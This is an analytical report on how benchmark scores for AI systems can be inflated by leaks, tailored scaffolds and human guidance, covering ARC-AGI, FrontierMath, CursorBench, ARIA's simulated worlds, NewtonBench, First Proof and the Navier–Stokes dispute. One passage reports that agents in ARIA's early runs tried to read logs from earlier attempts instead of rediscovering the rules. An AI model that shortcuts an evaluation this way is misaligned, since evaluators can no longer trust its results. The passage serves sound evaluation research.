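Early models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3, partly because they relied on familiar games, which shows that familiarity can lower a score as well as raise it. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly misidentified the new games as classics such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, then wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

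### Scaffolds written for known games

Someone who has played a public game can write its rules into the scaffold around a model. In tests with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This is only one pair of games, but the gap is hard to explain unless the scaffold contained much of the solution.

ARC Prize itself built a scaffold containing as much human knowledge as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, according to a copy of ARC Prize's rankings in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, while a general-purpose scaffold with memory and the ability to run code scored 5.2%. By July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a scaffold called Tycho at 100%. Tycho's description doesn't mention knowledge of particular games, but ARC Prize does not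 normally verify such entries, and anyone can practise on the public games.

ARC Prize therefore excluded custom scaffolds from its official rankings. The rule proved difficult to apply because every model needs some program to pass it the screen and keep track of earlier moves. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers.

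Those settings can change scores substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the semi-private games in September 2026 was 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets a model choose what notes to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's earlier reasoning. Neither scaffold contained hints about the games, so the 37-point difference seems to come from better memory.

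### Current scores

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The table gives selected scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. The ARC-AGI-3 column appears to show the better of the two results.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
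| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |

The best models have solved all three versions of ARC-AGI. At least nine models score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so they may all be failing the same item, which might be faulty.

The lower half of the table is more informative about lookalikes. Inkling 2 Small solves most of the older puzzles but hardly any of the games. Heavy practice on grid puzzles would produce this pattern, but so would a general weakness at long tasks, since the games require exploration and memory as well as reasoning.

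Practice on old puzzles cannot fully explain the leading models' results. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. The organisation considers this real progress towards generalisation, but not proof of general intelligence. However, developers had six months with the public games, long enough to generate many similar ones, and it is impossible to tell from the scores whether anyone did. Testing the models on new games with different controls and kinds of goal would help to settle the question.

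### Who keeps the secret

A company may have access to a benchmark that is kept secret from the public, even when the benchmark is used to test that company's model. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to nearly all the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

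In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders cannot easily verify such an agreement, and it does not rule out other uses, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores.

Comparing a model's scores on withheld problems and on problems its developer has is a direct check for leaks. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had 48 problems when Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, and OpenAI had the solutions to 28. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI did not have. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others, the opposite of what a leak would produce. With so few problems, the result is still compatible with an advantage of up to about 8 percentage points on the ones OpenAI had.

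OpenAI's later announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. If this comes from a single run on the same 48 problems, the model solved 47, including at least 19 of the 20 withheld ones. In that case, access to the other solutions could explain very little of the score.

Private test material can also enter training data by accident. CursorBench is a private programming test made by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Many of its tasks come from the company's internal code, which reduces the risk that models have seen them, as Jain explained in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (2026). Later in 2026, Cursor trained its own model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of its code. It did not know how much this had helped, so it left out the model's CursorBench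 score and removed the code from the data for later models. Cursor has since tested Grok 4.7 on an updated version, CursorBench 4.1.

Keeping the test in-house protected it from other companies' models but made this accident possible. An organisation that trains no models could not have made the same mistake, but to test a commercial model it would still have to send its questions to a company that trains models.

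### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in how long private and public ones remained useful. If secrecy protected benchmarks well, the private ones should have remained useful for longer.

They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be the best and fifth-best scores, and SE the standard error of the difference between them. Then

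*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE and saturation index = exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 if the top five models have equal scores and close to 0 if their scores are far apart. Values of 0.7 or more count as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that threshold.

The index depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For example, if the scores on a 400-question test are 90% and 86%, treating it as a 20-question test gives a high index of 0.86, while using all 400 questions gives a low index of 0.05. The choice affects the index values much more than the ranking of benchmarks.

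The comparison of public and private benchmarks is weak because only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study therefore cannot rule out a large benefit from keeping benchmarks private.

Saturation is also different from contamination. Models may reach the top of a secret test because they can now solve the problems, in which case the test has worked as intended. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that secrecy stops helping once developers know what kind of question to expect. Experience with the ARC puzzles supports that argument, though one cannot tell from scores alone whether models improved through practice on similar puzzles or through better reasoning in general.

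They also found that benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age, and gave ARC-AGI as an example. That result no longer holds for ARC-AGI-1, where the top five models now all score 98.5%, so the index is exactly 1.

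## Invented worlds and unsolved problems

Besides keeping questions secret, testers can ask for answers that no published text contains. They can invent a world with its own laws of nature and ask the system to discover them, or set a real problem whose solution is unpublished or unknown. Hidden guidance is still possible because people choose the instruments, the wording and the problem.

### Five worlds with secret laws

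ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes an experiment by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research. Its system, Albert, explores five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules, which differ from those on Earth. The agency keeps the details secret so they don't end up in training data.

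Albert is a scaffold that gives a language model several roles. After some initial measurements, the model proposes hypotheses, picks one, tests it with the world's three to six instruments, and repeats this until it submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. GPT and Gemini models then vote on how many of the world's rules the theory contains. Only fully correct rules count toward the score, and wrong rules don't lower it. ARIA runs each model three times in each world and counts only the best run.

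GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. In each of ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules. If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 overall and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16.

A typical run would do worse than this. A model that finds every rule in 30% of its runs has a 66% chance of a perfect score when only the best of three runs counts (1 − 0.7³). Because the scoring doesn't penalize wrong rules, a long list of guesses could also beat a short theory that fits the experiments.

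In some early runs, agents could see logs and shared folders from previous attempts and tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules. ARIA now isolates each run and restricts its memory.

ARIA also raises the concern that worlds made with a model's help might be "rigged in the models' favour". A model asked to invent an unfamiliar chemistry will probably choose rules that resemble ideas in its training text, and another model trained on similar text may find them easy to guess. An auditor could measure this by asking each model to guess the rules before it runs any experiments, then comparing the results with those for worlds whose rules came from people or a random generator. The instruments can also be hints, since a world with a thermometer but no scales is probably one where temperature matters and weight doesn't.

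### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 known laws, including gravitation, refraction and radioactive decay, instead of inventing whole worlds. It writes each law as a tree of operations and numbers, then changes items in the tree. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square, so that doubling the distance divides the force by 8 instead of 4. Easy laws are one or two changes away from the original. One or two further changes make a medium law, and one or two more make a hard one.

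The result is 108 altered laws. Each appears once alone, once in a simple system and once in a complex system, which makes 324 tasks. When the law is part of a system, the prompt includes the system's other equations. The model chooses inputs, sees the outputs and submits a formula, which counts as correct if it has the right form, even if its constants are wrong.

| Model | Easy law, alone | Hard law, alone | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
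|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 62.5% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2% | 36.8% | 40.3% | 2.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably do much better. But a high score today would be harder to interpret, because Zheng and colleagues published all the altered laws, and newer models may have been trained on them. A new set of altered laws would fix this. Researchers still use the benchmark, for instance in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026).

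Even a new alteration is partly a variation on something familiar. If a formula can be changed in five places, with four alternatives at each, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible formulas, including the original. Only 180 of them differ from the original in one or two places, so a model that recognises the original and expects a small change needs about 4 fewer bits of information to identify the altered formula. Another 2,944 differ in three or more places, and for those, knowing the original is almost no help.

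Models that depend heavily on the resemblance should do much worse on hard laws. GPT-5 lost 3 points between easy and hard laws presented alone, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 51. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that hard laws are also more complicated, which could also explain the drop. Testing models on the same law with and without its variable names would help separate the two causes. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) provides physics simulations in which the tester controls how much prior knowledge the model receives.

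The choice of variables is a bigger hint. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the relevant variables in NewtonBench are already known, much as they were when BACON found Kepler's law. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that benchmarks of this type leave the conceptual part of discovery "largely unprobed". In the simulated worlds of its own benchmark, the model places test particles, observes their noisy paths and must infer an unusual force law.

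*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) adds a useful control. Fourteen of its 15 basic scenes each change one law of ordinary physics. The control scene changes none, and contains three balls and a grey tile that does not affect their motion. A model that reports a strange law there is biased toward finding one, as a model trained only on overturned theories might be.

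### First Proof

An open problem has no known solution that could leak, but the literature may contain many useful ideas about it. First Proof, a project started by 11 researchers in mathematics and related fields, shows how much such ideas can matter. Its problems had already been solved, but the solvers had not yet published their solutions.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research, each of which has a proof of about five pages or less. They posted the answers in encrypted form, which fixed them in advance without revealing them, and released the decrypted answers on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

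The questions were less well protected. The team had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models with data sharing switched off. Google still keeps such chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. The team interpreted the terms of service as allowing OpenAI to keep a chat for longer once it has removed the link to the user, and allowing Google to keep for up to three years any chat its human reviewers have read.

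Under the project's rules, the AI was not supposed to rely on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of a problem, but companies applied these rules differently. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) pasted the questions into two versions of a Google DeepMind agent and did not intervene again. The agent solved six of the ten problems, according to the majority view of the experts they consulted, though two of seven experts rejected one of those proofs. The team e-mailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline to show that it had not seen the official answers.

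Feng's team chose the better of the two versions' answers. One version got four problems right on its own and the other got five, so choosing between them added one or two correct answers. The team warns that human selection can give a "potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with the AI's ability.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the company's ten attempts were probably correct. OpenAI initially believed a sixth was correct too, but later withdrew it. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it for more detail after feedback from experts, and picked the best of several attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* considers such suggestions "strictly against the rules". A suggestion to retry a strategy contains no new mathematics, but it reveals to the model which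 of its ideas an expert finds promising, much as a reward would.

The organisers therefore ran the tests themselves for the second batch, in June. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave each system ten new problems and up to 24 hours, with no further interaction. Only publicly available models were eligible, and the organisers published the code and logs. About 30 mathematicians reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

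| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 (a technical fault prevented one attempt) | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 (technical faults affected the run) | $1,014 |

Together, the systems solved seven of the final ten problems. The organisers had tried candidate problems on other public models beforehand, and those models had solved none of these ten, so the score is not an estimate of how often the systems could prove a typical result.

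Each contributor also had to write down in advance what was new about the proof, which makes borrowed ideas easier to recognise. Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Schwartz had answered in a published paper. Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the published proof. One reused the paper's terminology and its labels *B*, *T*, *D* and *H* without citing it.

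ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about randomly disturbed equations was much more original. It used a different method from the contributors' proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three reviewers rated it essentially flawless. Both problems met the same standard of secrecy, but only this one required much that had not already been published.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

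In September 2026, OpenAI's system proved that smooth fluid motion can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question had been open for about 90 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. A version in the proof-checking language Lean confirms the argument.

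OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how this happened. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents received the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that ask for a proof of smoothness, and others received those that ask for a disproof, so the wording did not reveal which was true. One group soon solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups. The final group had about 10,000 agents, and the proof came 88 hours after the start. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in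 the "millions of dollars".

The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had been using several companies' models, including Codex, on closely related problems. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that the Euler equations can also break down under a smooth outside force.

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster does not know how OpenAI reconstructed the details of the pair's approach so quickly. He asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the model had had access to the Codex prompts. By Buckmaster's account, Bubeck said no, but would not say whether its training had involved user data. Buckmaster has said that he is not making an accusation and does not know whether OpenAI used the pair's data. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from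 credit* covers a separate dispute over credit and reports that Bubeck apologized for one remark.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. In its announcement, OpenAI also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a stronger denial, that it is "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system, even through training.

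The two statements are consistent if the remaining doubt is about older prompts. Buckmaster says the pair made their main breakthrough on 15 August, after most of a year of slow progress. If the stronger denial is correct, the breakthrough cannot have reached the model through Codex, but earlier drafts might have.

A resemblance between the two approaches is weak evidence of copying, because Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the strategy of using an outside force. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the strategy there. OpenAI says that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's and that its Euler result needs no outside force. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but one borrowed idea could still lead to a different proof.

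Better evidence would be details that OpenAI's proof shares with the pair's private drafts and that appear nowhere in print, such as an unusual intermediate step, a label or a mistake. Schwartz's labels were telling for the same reason. Several such matches would be hard to attribute to chance. The agents' logs could show where each main idea first appeared and which pages the agents had just read.

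An independent auditor could not tell from logs what a model learned in training, and would also need OpenAI's records of which user data went into it, and when. According to the announcement, training of the new model began on 28 August, so the date alone does not rule out that the August work was included. The auditor could also run a membership test comparing the private drafts with similar drafts that nobody had sent to OpenAI. A negative result would be weak evidence, since a single idea may leave no measurable trace.

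The rumour is a form of guidance that OpenAI openly acknowledges. Even if it contained no mathematics, it suggested that problems this difficult could now be solved, which may have affected how much computing power the company was willing to use.

### Disclosures and grades of autonomy

First Proof asked participants in the informal tests after its second batch for a complete transcript, full details of human involvement, and a record of the computing used. Feng and colleagues publish a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists the prompts and responses in order and marks which came from people. Their card has two human entries, the original question and a standard request to check and format the answer. A card for the Navier–Stokes effort would be much longer, since its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge access to all its prompts.

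A literature search is also needed, because a transcript cannot show that an idea was new. Ding and colleagues found that 17 of 24 automated research systems had released their prompts, but only nine reported any method of checking novelty. Someone also has to read the cited papers. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted solution to one problem relied on a quoted theorem that does not appear in the cited source.

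*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a system plans and runs experiments to answer a question that people have defined. At level 5, it identifies important problems and creates new concepts without human intervention. The scale does not measure scientific merit, so a system could score highly for rediscovering something well known. A proposal for mathematics deals with this by grading novelty separately from the AI's share of the work.

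A single grade can also obscure how people and the system divided the work. Ding and colleagues instead rate a system separately on initiative, judgement, execution, iteration and accountability. In the Navier–Stokes effort, the agents did nearly all the mathematics, but people chose the problem and decided where to concentrate the agents, so initiative was partly human.

### Can a model invent a premise?

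Such grades do not settle whether language models can form new premises at all, a question Zahavy raised in January 2026. Zahavy distinguishes induction, which finds a general rule in many cases, from deduction, which works out what follows from given premises, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. In Zahavy's account, models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but cannot make the abductive "jump".

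The main example is general relativity. Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced it, because Newton's theory fitted every known measurement except Mercury's orbit. Deduction could not have produced it either, because the equivalence of gravity and acceleration was one of the theory's premises. Einstein reached that premise by imagining what a falling person would feel, and language models have no physical experience.

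The Navier–Stokes result does not refute this. The equations were fixed, the Clay Institute had written out the possible answers, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already found a promising direction. Zahavy also limits the proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences and maintains that mathematics needs jumps of its own. But OpenAI's agents had to construct a flow that nobody had described, with very large terms that cancel precisely. If this counts as deduction, deduction includes much of what mathematicians call creative work. In April, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) could still say that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own outside highly constrained domains, but that is no longer a reasonable description.

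Two of Zahavy's own examples also weaken the argument. Zahavy says ARC puzzles require an abductive leap because a few pairs of grids are too little data for induction. Even allowing for practice on similar puzzles, the best models' near-perfect scores are hard to reconcile with a general inability to make such leaps. Zahavy also grants that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's physics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. A system that can notice a contradiction has a reason to look for new premises even when the measurements show no problem.

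A narrower claim remains, that models cannot choose the right new premise in physics when data are scarce. None of the successes above tests it. Albert's models could run as many experiments as they liked within 24 hours. First Proof supplied exact statements to prove, and its organisers say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI can produce interesting conjectures or definitions.

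Designers of an invented world could test for novel reasoning by giving a system two laws that fit every available measurement but contradict each other under conditions that no instrument can reach. The system would have to propose a replacement for the laws and predict what happens under those conditions, and the designers could then check the prediction in the simulator. To avoid steering the system, they would have to fix the instruments and the wording of the problem before anyone chose the true law.
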